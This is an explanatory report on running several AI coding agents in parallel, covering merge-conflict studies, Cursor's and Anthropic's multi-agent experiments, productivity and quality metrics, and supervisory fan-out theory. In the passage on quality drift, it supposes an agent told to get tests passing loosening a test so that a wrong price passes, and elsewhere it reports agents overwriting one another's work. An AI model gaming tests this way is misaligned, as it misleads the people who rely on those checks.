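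Superset makes a tool for running coding agents in parallel, and its guide *Run three AI coding tasks in parallel, then review each change* lists other things that a worktree doesn't separate. Two test servers can't use the same port, the numbered address where a program receives requests. Agents may also give their containers (isolated environments for running software) the same name, or together reach an outside service's request limit.

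### How often agents' pull requests conflict

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, measured the first kind of collision. They took 107,026 pull requests from AIDev, a collection of more than 930,000 that five coding agents had opened on GitHub, and tried merging them into the main code. Git reported a conflict in 27.67%. The rate was 15% for GitHub's Copilot, 26% for Claude Code and 32% for Codex, although only 779 of the pull requests came from Claude Code. The study identifies the agents but not the models behind them.

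The conflict rate rose with the size of the pull request, from 9.9% at about two lines to nearly 30% at about 25 lines, then leveled off a little above 30%.

These figures probably overstate how often agents' work conflicts in general. Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged pull requests because Git keeps no record of conflicts that people resolved before merging. Their sample therefore contains only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging. They also had no matching sample of human work. They cite an earlier study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual attention, so conflicts were already common before agents.

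A conflict with the main code doesn't necessarily involve a second agent. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) tested directly for conflicts between agents' pull requests by merging pairs that were open in the same repository at the same time. Conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs from the same agent product (19.8%) and 48 of 115 pairs from different products (41.7%).

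The same researchers later withdrew their interpretation of that result as a reason not to mix products. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared both kinds of pair within 60 repositories and found rates of 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

They also found that 79 of the 167 conflicts were between pull requests that had edited no files in common. This can happen when the agents start from different versions of the main code. Suppose agent A copies the main code and edits the checkout page. A colleague then changes that page in the main code, and agent B takes a fresh copy and edits only the search page. B's branch contains the colleague's checkout change, which can conflict with A's. The researchers managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting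 version, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Superset's advice to start every agent from the same version should therefore prevent many conflicts, especially if the developer also merges the results soon.

Tasks overlap less often than the conflict rates suggest. Among 577,045 pairs of pull requests open at the same time, only 7.4% edited the same file. But the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents make three pairs, while ten make 45, and about three of those 45 would share a file at that rate.

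There's no good estimate of how often changes merge cleanly but break the program. Xia and colleagues looked for such failures in 417 pairs of merged pull requests from Django, a web framework. They had agents redo both tasks separately and then combined the results. In 834 runs, they found one case where a test failed only in the combination. They then wrote tasks in which one change altered a function that the other agent had to use, and GPT-5.5's code broke in 105 of 108 runs. Developers had already reviewed the real pull requests and probably made them compatible, while the researchers designed the other tasks to conflict, so the true rate could be almost anywhere between the two results.

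### Two agents on one task

When two tasks overlap, agents might be able to resolve the conflict by talking to each other. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same part of a program. The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could exchange messages. The researchers then merged the results and ran the tests for both features.

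GPT-5 completed 315 of the 652 tasks when one agent built both features, but only 183 when two agents built one each. Claude Sonnet 4.5's total fell from 307 to 168. The other three models, MiniMax-M2 and two versions of Qwen3, also did worse in pairs. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Exchanging messages reduced the conflicts Git reported but didn't help the agents complete more tasks. In one case, two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups items, such as users by city. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. They never settled whether the function should treat "CA" and "ca" as the same place by default. One agent chose the right default, the other reported using the opposite, and the task failed.

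Those models date from 2025, but newer ones have the same trouble. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of requests. In the contradictory pairs, the obvious solutions clash. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants it in descending order, so both agents rewrite the same line. In the complementary pairs, the agents have to agree on how their parts will connect. The costs below are relative to one agent handling both requests.

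| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Complementary pairs solved | Cost on contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, each told the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
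| Two at once, told to agree on each change first | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |

Agents working one after the other solved more than three times as many of the contradictory pairs as agents working at the same time, at about the same cost. Mediratta and colleagues found the same pattern with three other models, each in two agent programs.

In 58% of the failures where parallel agents made contradictory changes, each agent's change passed its own tests, so a developer who checked the two sessions separately would have approved both.

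Both studies used tasks chosen because they interact, so these success rates don't apply to unrelated tasks. For interacting tasks, the cheapest arrangement was also the most successful, which supports Anthropic's advice to give tasks that share files to a single session.

### A to-do application with no preparation

Kotliarskyi's chaotic test of Symphony on an unprepared application, a simple to-do list, shows what can happen when nobody separates the tasks. In a ticket called "Manage This Project", he told an agent to check the board and file feature requests in an endless loop. Symphony passed the requests to other agents. According to *Building Symphony*, these agents kept damaging one another's changes, got stuck in merge conflicts and had trouble setting up an environment to run the program.

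Kotliarskyi blames the lack of a good engineering setup but doesn't list what was missing. Judging by what his team had built for its own product, the to-do application probably needed end-to-end tests, better documentation and a reliable way for each agent to run its own copy. An agent that can't run the program can't check its own change, and without tests it won't notice that it has broken someone else's. The application's small size probably added to the problem, because most new features would have touched the same few files.

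### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes a first attempt in which all the agents had equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, and each agent had to lock the file before writing to it so that two wouldn't take the same task. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three.

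Lin tried running the agents without locks. An agent could write to the file unless the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but no agent was in charge, and the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes instead.

Giving agents separate roles solved most of this. Planner agents divided up the project, worker agents each completed one task, and a judge agent decided at the end of each round whether to continue. The team kept revising the design, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final version, in which planners can hand parts of the project to subplanners. Each worker has its own copy of the code, never communicates with other workers, and sends a report to its planner when it finishes.

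For a while, every change also had to pass through an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts. The integrator became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers, so the team removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

The team had also required every commit to be completely correct, so a single typo could stop the whole system because many agents would rush to fix it and overwrite each other's work. Lin decided to accept a small, steady number of errors and suggests a cleanup pass before release. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour.

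The agents also competed for the machine's resources. Hundreds of them compiled the program at once, which overloaded the disk, and tools such as Git made them wait for shared locks. In a later run, the agents split the browser into self-contained packages, which greatly reduced the time they spent waiting for it to compile.

Cursor could tolerate errors in its browser because it never intended the browser for outside use. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes the chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that the browser "kind of works". A company with paying customers would have to include fixing the errors in its costs.

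### Anthropic's compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with a much simpler design. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler. They had no orchestrator and couldn't send each other messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the repository, and if two tried to claim the same task, the second had to pick another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

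Running the agents in parallel worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this by splitting the kernel into many smaller problems. He used GCC, an established compiler that can already build the kernel, for most of the files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the bug had to involve one of the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and an agent could narrow the search by compiling more of them with GCC. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and those took further work.

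Toward the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added continuous integration, which automatically tests each new commit, and stricter rules to stop agents from submitting such changes. He reports that new features and fixes still frequently broke existing code as the compiler neared the limits of the model's ability. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, although it uses GCC for one step on ordinary PC processors.

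### What the remedies cost

Dividing work by file or module is the obvious remedy, but it requires knowing in advance which files each task will touch. ParallelPilot's planner, for example, checks for tasks that would edit the same files. Subramanian and colleagues tried to predict whether two pull requests would touch the same file, using their descriptions and other early information. Given one pair that shared a file and one that didn't, their best method identified the pair that did about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dividing work by file also wouldn't have prevented the wrong price, since the caching code and the bulk update could easily be in different files.

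For tasks that depend on each other, the developer can set an order. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested this with one agent that changed invoice amounts from dollars to cents and another that wrote code to add them up. Without coordination, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to produce a working combination in any of 15 runs. A vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file made no difference. With a plan that put the currency change first, all 15 runs succeeded. The plan also told the second agent the exact new format, so the order may not fully explain the improvement. Muku also built the planner being tested. But Xia and colleagues got a similar result from information alone, when a short message describing the other change rescued 82% of their runs.

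Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 repositories to estimate how much ordering pull requests to avoid overlaps slows work down. Handling them one at a time prevented all overlaps but made the work take 167% longer in the median repository. Delaying only those that seemed likely to overlap prevented about 92% of overlaps and added 65% to the time. Even scheduling with every overlap known in advance added 33%.

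A merge queue lets agents work at the same time but merges their changes one by one, as Gas Town's Refinery did. Each change must pass the tests together with everything merged before it. If the tests take ten minutes, a simple queue can merge six changes an hour. That's enough for Twill's two pull requests an hour, but at Cursor's peak, the queue would have had to test and merge each commit in less than four seconds.

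A queue also catches only the errors its tests check for. To catch the wrong price, a test would have to look up an item, change its price with the bulk update and look it up again. Agent A had no information about the bulk update and agent B had none about the cache, so someone who knows about both changes has to think of that test.

Conflicts in the text are much faster to find. In Subramanian and colleagues' records, a trial merge typically took 0.02 seconds, so a developer can test every pair of branches while the agents are still working instead of trying to predict which ones will conflict.

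Agents can resolve many of these conflicts too, as they did at Cursor and Anthropic. Mediratta and colleagues found that an automatic resolver raised Claude's success on contradictory pairs only from 14% to 16%, but the resolver was a very small model that Khatua and colleagues had trained for trivial conflicts. A full coding agent would probably do better, though it can also settle a conflict by discarding the other agent's work. When agents worked in turn on contradictory pairs, the second overwrote much of the first one's code in 23% of handoffs. Letting agents see the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, apparently because they mistook the other agent's changes for failed attempts at their own task.

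Collisions outside the worktree are the easiest to prevent. Each agent can have its own port and test database, or even its own machine. This takes some setup and more computing power, and the developer has to know what the agents share.

### A limit or a price

If nobody can split a task, conflicts limit the number of agents that can work on it, sometimes to one. Carlini's 16 agents were stuck on the kernel until he found a way to divide it, and adding agents before then would only have produced more fixes for them to overwrite. Cursor went from 20 agents obstructing each other to hundreds working at once. In both cases the limit came from how people had organized the work.

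Even when agents can divide the work, running several mostly adds cost. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with one that could start subagents, on tasks that involved building a whole program. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the test pass rate by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. This held for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well.

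Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but often because they checked more of the work. On one of these tasks, rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests and a team passed 77%. With an added instruction to examine the original program first, the single agent reached 75%. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only two percentage points.

Resolving conflicts is only part of that extra cost, which includes everything the subagents do. The study also covers agents sharing a single job, whereas a developer with unrelated tickets can give each to a separate agent and has much less to coordinate. For someone running three to ten sessions on such tasks, conflicts are unlikely to be the limiting factor. They still add to the work of supervising, because a failure like the wrong price may appear days later, and whoever investigates it has to understand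 two changes that looked correct when they were approved.

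## Whether the extra output is real and its quality holds

People who favor running many agents usually cite counts of commits or pull requests. According to Kotliarskyi and colleagues, some OpenAI teams merged six times as many pull requests in their first three weeks with Symphony. Groth's agents made 5,001 commits in two weeks, while one of his products had received 363 from January to early September.

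These counts are probably accurate, but they measure how often somebody saved or merged a change. They don't measure whether customers got better software, or how much work the changes left for reviewers and whoever modifies the code next.

### What Groth and OpenAI counted

Groth's two numbers cover different software. The 5,001 commits went into five repositories, which hold two applications, the backend, the website and an admin tool, while the 363 went into Backdrop alone. Groth gives Backdrop's own total for the two weeks as 2,028, or about 1,000 a week, which is still about a hundred times the rate of about ten a week earlier in the year.

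The increase in commits doesn't mean Groth did a hundred times as much work, because the size of a commit also changed. He used to work for a day or more before committing, while an agent that commits every small step could make 20 commits for the same day's work. His earlier weekly totals were also very uneven. Of the 363 commits, 144 came in one week in March, and twelve weeks had none.

The rise also came in two stages. While Groth was running orchestrators in Codex, Backdrop got between 65 and 92 commits a week for most of September. After he moved the same setup to Claude Code, the count reached 1,516 in one week. He used orchestrators in both periods, so orchestration alone can't explain the second jump.

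Pull requests are a somewhat better guide, since each usually contains a complete change. Backdrop merged 478 in the two weeks, and Sensei merged 662 in five days. Someone reviewing only Sensei's for ten hours a day would have had about four and a half minutes for each. In Groth's system, fresh agents do the reviewing, so he relies heavily on their judgment.

OpenAI gives a percentage increase but no starting number. A team that went from one pull request a week to six and a team that went from 50 to 300 would both report a 500% increase. The figure also covers only three weeks, and a team with a new tool may begin by clearing a backlog of small jobs.

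Another reason for the increase, according to Kotliarskyi and colleagues, is that each change now takes engineers so little effort that they try speculative ideas and keep the results that look promising. Some of those results may be valuable, but the team had previously decided that such ideas weren't worth an engineer's time, so on average they are probably worth less than the work the team was already doing.

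Pull request counts also depend on how a team divides its work. One Symphony ticket can produce several pull requests, and Russo has his agent split features into pieces small enough to understand. Splitting a feature into five pull requests makes it easier to review, but also raises the count from one to five.

### Measures that are harder to inflate

Kam warns that people game lines of code and pull request counts. If managers praise high counts, engineers have a reason to split their changes and choose easy tickets over a hard one. Doerrfeld reports that Kam's alternatives are to track rollbacks (changes a team withdraws after release) and re-prompts (times someone has to instruct an agent again). Kam judges success by what customers get out of the product.

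Rollback and re-prompt counts can be misleading too. A team that doesn't notice a fault won't roll back the change that caused it, and a developer who accepts poor work rarely re-prompts. But unlike commit counts, neither figure automatically improves when a team adds agents.

Another approach is to weight each pull request by its size. Epoch AI had a language model estimate how many hours a person would have needed for each one, so splitting a feature into five pull requests shouldn't change its total much. METR found that such estimates came within a factor of two or three of people's own estimates, but it gave the model full transcripts of the work. Epoch used only the diffs and some basic information about each pull request, and it cautions that METR's check doesn't apply to its estimates. Even a perfect estimate would measure effort rather than usefulness, since an agent could do the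 equivalent of a week's work on a feature that nobody uses.

Averages across whole companies are much lower than OpenAI's figure. DX, which sells engineering analytics, followed 40 companies from November 2024 to February 2026. Their use of AI rose significantly, and they produced about 10% more pull requests. The period starts before many developers ran several agents, and the average includes people who hardly used AI. DX's figure is still a better guide to what ordinary companies gained in those months than OpenAI's, which covers three weeks on a few teams at the company that makes Codex.

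### What happens to the changes in review

A 2025 report by the analytics company Faros covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. According to Dubach, teams that used a lot of AI merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%, and the usual measures of organization-wide software delivery stayed flat. LeadDev's *The rise of coding with parallel agents* (2025) used the review figure to argue that oversight could become a bottleneck, more so with several agents, although the Faros report was about AI assistance in general.

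Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) analyzed two years of records, up to March 2026, from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

| Change with high AI use | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | +21% | +34% per developer |
| Pull requests merged | +98% | +16% per developer |
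| Average size of a pull request | +154% | +51% |
| Time in review | +91% | +200% on average, +442% at the median |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |

The companies in the two reports differ, so the table doesn't show a reliable trend from one year to the next.

Review time can grow much faster than the number of changes. If a team can review ten pull requests a day and nine arrive, none has to wait long. But if eleven arrive each day, the backlog grows by one a day, and after 20 working days a new pull request has two days' work ahead of it. Teams can shorten the queue by merging unreviewed changes, and such merges rose by 31%.

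Reviewing also takes effort. *Balancing AI tensions*, from DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, calls this a "verification tax", because developers save time writing code but spend much of it auditing that code. Faros found that developers dealt with 67% more pull requests a day, which also means more switching between them.

The number of epics (large features that take several weeks) finished per developer rose by 66%, which is harder to explain by splitting work into smaller pieces. But among the 10% of teams with deployment records, releases per week fell by 11%, so code was entering the main version faster than it reached users.

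### More bugs, but how many more

In the 2026 data, bugs per pull request rose by 29%, and incidents (failures in running systems, such as outages) per pull request rose by 243%. Osmani repeats the 243% figure as evidence of falling quality, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Monthly incidents rose by 58% and merged pull requests per developer by 16%. At a single company with a constant number of developers, those changes would raise incidents per pull request by about 36%. The figures come from different sets of teams, and a few teams that started with almost no incidents could have pushed the average up. The 243% figure is therefore not good evidence that AI makes each change three times as likely to cause an outage.

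Osmani also describes the defect rate as rising from 9% to 54%, but these figures are the two reports' increases in bugs per developer, not shares of defective code.

Larger pull requests could explain the increase in bugs. If a pull request is 51% larger and has 29% more bugs, it may have fewer bugs per line than before. Faros plans to examine this in a later edition. But customers are affected by the total number of bugs, which rises when developers ship more code at the same error rate.

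Code churn, the ratio of deleted lines to added lines, rose by 861%. Teams might be throwing away AI-written code soon after accepting it, or they might be replacing old systems that had been too expensive to change. The records don't show which, because they don't include the age of the deleted lines.

Faros has an interest in these findings, since its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes tools that track AI-generated code and enforce rules on its use. *Frequently Asked Questions* also acknowledges that the findings apply only to organizations on the company's platform. The 2026 report has no comparison group of teams that kept using little AI, even though a team's workload, staff and products may all have changed over two years. It also includes only statistically significant changes, so readers can't see which measures stayed the same.

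But others have found something similar. Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025* summarizes DORA's survey, in which greater AI use was associated with more software delivered but also more failed changes and rework. The evidence on review time is more mixed. Velosa cites a year-long study of 300 engineers at one technology company, where review cycles became 31.8% shorter. Long review queues therefore seem to depend on how a company introduces AI as well as on the amount of code written.

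None of this isolates the effect of running agents in parallel. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the 2026 report came from agents that acted without a person starting them. If a developer started six sessions and submitted six pull requests, all six would count as started by a person, so the data could include a good deal of parallel work without identifying it as parallel.

### Google DeepMind's 88%

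虎嗅网 reports that AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September 2026, but only 11.9% of pull requests were fully autonomous. The other 88.1% needed people to set the direction, correct the agent or rewrite important parts.

"Fully autonomous" here means that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions, so a change that took three short messages is grouped with one where a developer rewrote a core module. Even when each message is short, supervising several agents can take many of them. If the agents produce 20 changes a day and 88% need at least three rounds, the developer has to write more than 50 messages a day and recall the relevant work before each one.

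Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. Parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. On 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster release schedule.

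The two accounts are compatible if AI contributes to every new model while something else limits the pace. AI research needs computing power and experiments that take a long time to run, so writing code faster helps only until those become the bottleneck. An ordinary software team doesn't have to wait for training runs, so it might gain more.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a larger effect. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

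Anthropic had reported a much larger increase in its engineers' output, which PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science* puts at eightfold per quarter by May. Output and model improvement are different measures, so the figures needn't match. But if engineers produce eight times as much and the models improve twice as fast, much of the extra output isn't turning into faster progress.

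METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

### Why several agents are hard to time

A controlled trial should be more reliable than counts or company estimates, but it is hard to measure how long each task takes when developers run agents in parallel. In an experiment METR began in August 2025, developers listed the tasks they planned to do. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded their time.

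Suppose a developer starts an agent on a bug at 10:00, works on something else until 10:40, and then spends five minutes checking the fix. By the clock, the bug took 45 minutes, but it took perhaps ten minutes of the developer's attention. With four agents running from 10:00 to noon, timing each task by the clock would record eight hours of work in two. Counting only attention avoids that, but the developer has to remember how they divided the morning, and the other task may have taken longer because of the interruptions. If the developer wasn't allowed to use AI on that other task, working without AI would then look slower than it is.

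METR considers this timing problem smaller than the problem of developers and tasks missing from its trial. One participant admitted holding back issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. But timing would be a central problem in a trial of parallel agents.

In METR's study from the first half of 2025, AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. Its later trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the earlier study, AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18%, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

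METR is considering an alternative trial in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Researchers could then compare the work people finish in a week without having to divide an hour among four agents. But METR expects that even more AI users would refuse to take part and that the trial would be worse at detecting small effects.

METR also had a language model estimate how long the tasks in seven staff members' January transcripts would have taken without AI. They appeared to complete the tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster with it. The researcher who did the analysis believes the true gain is substantially lower, and METR presents the result as a soft upper bound. The estimates can overstate the gain because people ask agents to do things they would otherwise have skipped. If an agent makes an unnecessary chart that would have taken ten hours by hand, it doesn't free those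 hours for other work.

In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Even the lower figure may be too high, since METR (2026) notes that public estimates from surveys have tended to exceed those from field experiments.

### How code gets worse while its tests pass

These totals don't show quality drift. In a hypothetical online shop, one agent writes a function that displays prices on invoices. A second agent, asked to improve the order emails, doesn't find it and writes another. A third agent writes one for refunds. Each change is sensible on its own and passes its tests. Months later, the shop starts selling in Japan, where prices have no decimals, and an agent corrects the first function it finds, so invoices show ¥500 but emails still show ¥500.00.

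A test might catch the faulty email. An agent told to get the tests passing could then fix the function, or it could loosen the test to accept any price that contains "500". The loosened test passes, but it would also accept ¥1500. Every later agent relies on that test to check whether its own change is safe.

On a team that writes its own code, somebody will probably remember that a price function already exists. If agents wrote all three price functions and a reviewer only skimmed them, perhaps nobody will. Whoever writes the next instruction then won't specify which function to use, and an agent looking for an example to copy may choose any of them. Yegge had reached the point of asking agents to explain features he had approved.

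Human teams wrote tangled code like this long before agents did, particularly when they were in a hurry, but agents can produce it much faster, and theirs is harder to spot. Faros observes that AI-written code often looks idiomatic and well named, which hides its structural faults. A duplicated price function, for example, looks correct when read alone because its only fault is that it repeats existing code.

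Hashimoto's discarded notification code and the duplicated lemmas in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are examples of correct but badly structured work.

The measurements are less clear than the examples. DX's *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) found that code maintainability improved in the second quarter of 2026 while trust in AI-written code fell, although the two had previously moved together in DX's data. AI also improved documentation and sped up onboarding. But pull requests became larger and reviews slower, and DX's overall index of developer experience fell from 67 to 65 over four quarters.

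That is evidence against the simplest drift argument, that agents make all code harder to work with. A developer who can ask an agent to explain an unfamiliar file may find the codebase easier to understand, even if it contains three price functions, but may still worry that changing one will break something. A few quarters may also be too short for the worst effects to appear, since duplicated code causes little trouble until someone has to change every copy.

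The bugs and reopened tickets in Faros's data could equally come from drift, larger changes or hurried review. A better test of drift would measure how long developers take to add the same feature to a codebase before and after a year of heavy agent use.

### Tests, reviewer agents and scheduled clean-up

Developers who favor many agents reply that they can manage drift with the same agents that cause it. The strongest example is the OpenAI team behind Symphony, which had no human-written code in its repository and couldn't rely on people to tidy up by hand. Besides tests and guardrails, the team used the tickets that agents file about problems they notice. Some of these tickets propose reorganizing code, and Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that other agents pick up many of them.

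After about six months of having agents write all the code, the team could still add features, which shows that such a codebase doesn't have to collapse quickly. But this is the team's account of its own product, and it doesn't measure duplication or whether changes became harder to make. A company with a ten-year-old application may also be unable to reproduce the conditions of a repository designed for agents from the start.

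Each safeguard catches different faults. Tests can detect the wrong price in an email if someone wrote a test for it and no agent has weakened that test. A reviewer agent could find the duplicate functions if it searches the rest of the repository, but probably won't if it sees only the diff. A scheduled clean-up can combine the three functions into one, but that change could also break something, so its safety depends on the tests.

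Symphony automatically retries flaky checks, which are tests that sometimes fail even when the code is correct. This saves people from rerunning them, but it can also hide a real fault that appears in one run out of ten, because the two kinds of failure look the same.

In the 2026 Faros report, reviewer agents reviewed 25% of pull requests, up from none in the earlier data, while bugs per pull request rose. Adding a reviewer agent therefore doesn't guarantee steady quality, though bugs might have risen more without them.

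Sources disagree in a similar way about good engineering practices in general. DORA concluded from its 2025 surveys that strong foundations protect a company from the downsides of AI, but Faros found the same deterioration in companies with strong practices as in the others. Faros's records cover events that people may not notice when they answer a survey, though practices that suited human developers may also need changing for agents. Faros recommends limits on the size of agents' pull requests, quality checks that agents' code must pass before anyone sees it, and human review for the riskiest areas. These suggestions are reasonable, but Faros hasn't shown that companies following them have fewer bugs.

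The comparison should also count the effort spent on clean-up. Steinberger spends about a fifth of his time on it, even with agents doing the work. If one agent adds a duplicate function on Monday and another removes it on Friday, the team has landed two more pull requests but the software is unchanged. An unknown part of OpenAI's 500% could be work of this kind.

### What running many at once adds

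A single agent can cause drift too. Over twelve tasks, each in a separate session, it may write a second price function because it never looked for the first. But the first is at least in the code, where a careful agent could find it.

Two agents working at the same time don't have that chance. They start from the same version of the code, in which neither function exists yet, so searching their own worktrees won't help, and each writes its own. Git will usually merge both without a conflict because they are in different files. This is the one cause of drift that comes directly from working in parallel. A developer can reduce it by writing shared functions before starting the agents, or by having an agent look for duplicates each time a batch of work is merged.

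The other effects come from the amount of code and the attention it gets. A developer who merges 30 changes a day has less time for each than one who merges five, whether one fast agent or ten slow ones wrote them. More changes also accumulate between clean-ups. Someone who runs six agents but merges only code they understand may cause less drift than someone who runs one and accepts everything.

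Research on agent teams has mostly measured whether the finished program passes its tests. To measure how much drift the parallel work itself causes, researchers would have to give the same tasks to one agent in sequence and to several at once, then have developers maintain both programs for a few months. Groth's repositories might allow a rough version of that comparison. Backdrop went from about ten commits a week to more than a thousand, and work on the next few large features should show whether it has become harder to change.

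## How the reports compare with research on supervising fleets of machines

More than twenty years before developers began running coding agents in parallel, robotics researchers were studying how many machines one person could supervise. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich argued that the point of a robot's independence is to let a person get more done with the same attention. They proposed measuring this by fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep usefully busy.

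Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula as:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

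Suppose a robot can work alone for 30 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help. While it works, the operator can help three other robots for 10 seconds each. Adding the first robot, which is the "+ 1", makes four.

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and telling it. For a developer, only the last step involves typing. Olsen and Goodrich expected the second step, regaining the context, to limit fan-out most, however capable the robots became.

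Neglect time depends partly on the operator's standards. Crandall and colleagues point out that someone who accepts lower average performance can leave each robot alone for longer. Much of the disagreement over how many coding agents to run is about how low a performance to accept. Hashimoto wants to understand all the code he ships, so he has to return to an agent before it builds much on a design he would reject. Yegge expected to find mistakes later, so he could leave his agents alone for much longer.

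A long neglect time can also be misleading. Slower robots take longer to reach the next obstacle, so an operator can supervise more of them without getting more done. The same would be true of slower coding agents.

### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each machine as soon as it needs help. But two may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one has a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time:

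fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes the time a machine queues while the operator helps another, and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count the effort of recalling what a machine was doing as part of interaction time. This lowers the result as much as counting it as waiting time would, because the formula adds the two times. They intend the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction of what a particular person can manage.

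### The same formula with coding agents

The times below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the formula, and nobody measured them.

| Agent works alone for | Developer interacts for | Waiting or recall | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | None | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes, including 10 of review | None | About 2 |
| 2 hours | 15 minutes | None | 9 |

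The first result is at the top of the three to five sessions that OpenAI's engineers found comfortable. Five minutes of waiting or recall lowers it to three, the number that most of Long and colleagues' interviewees usually ran. Ten minutes of review lowers it to about two, even without waiting. The two-hour run allows nine agents, but a longer run may also produce more code to read, and another 30 minutes of review would lower the result to fewer than four.

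These figures mostly fall within the range of three to ten reported by people who talk to every agent themselves. This only weakly supports the formula, since other plausible assumptions would give different answers. The formula is more useful for showing what would change fan-out. In the first row, fan-out would rise from five to nine if better briefs halved the interaction time, or if agents could work alone for twice as long.

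A faster model would have the opposite effect. If an agent finished the same 20-minute task in ten minutes but still needed five minutes of attention, fan-out would fall from five to three, though the developer could still complete twelve tasks an hour. The number of agents someone runs is therefore a poor measure of how much they get done.

Five agents would also take up all of the developer's time, because each needs five minutes out of every 25. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would keep the developer busy 60% of the time and four would take 80%, so three would be the sensible limit.

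### Giving people more robots than they could use

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), directly measured how many robots one person kept moving at once, on average. They gave each of eight people 18 simulated robots and had them race to find ten targets in a maze, with cash prizes for the fastest. The maze's layout appeared on the screen only after the robots had explored it.

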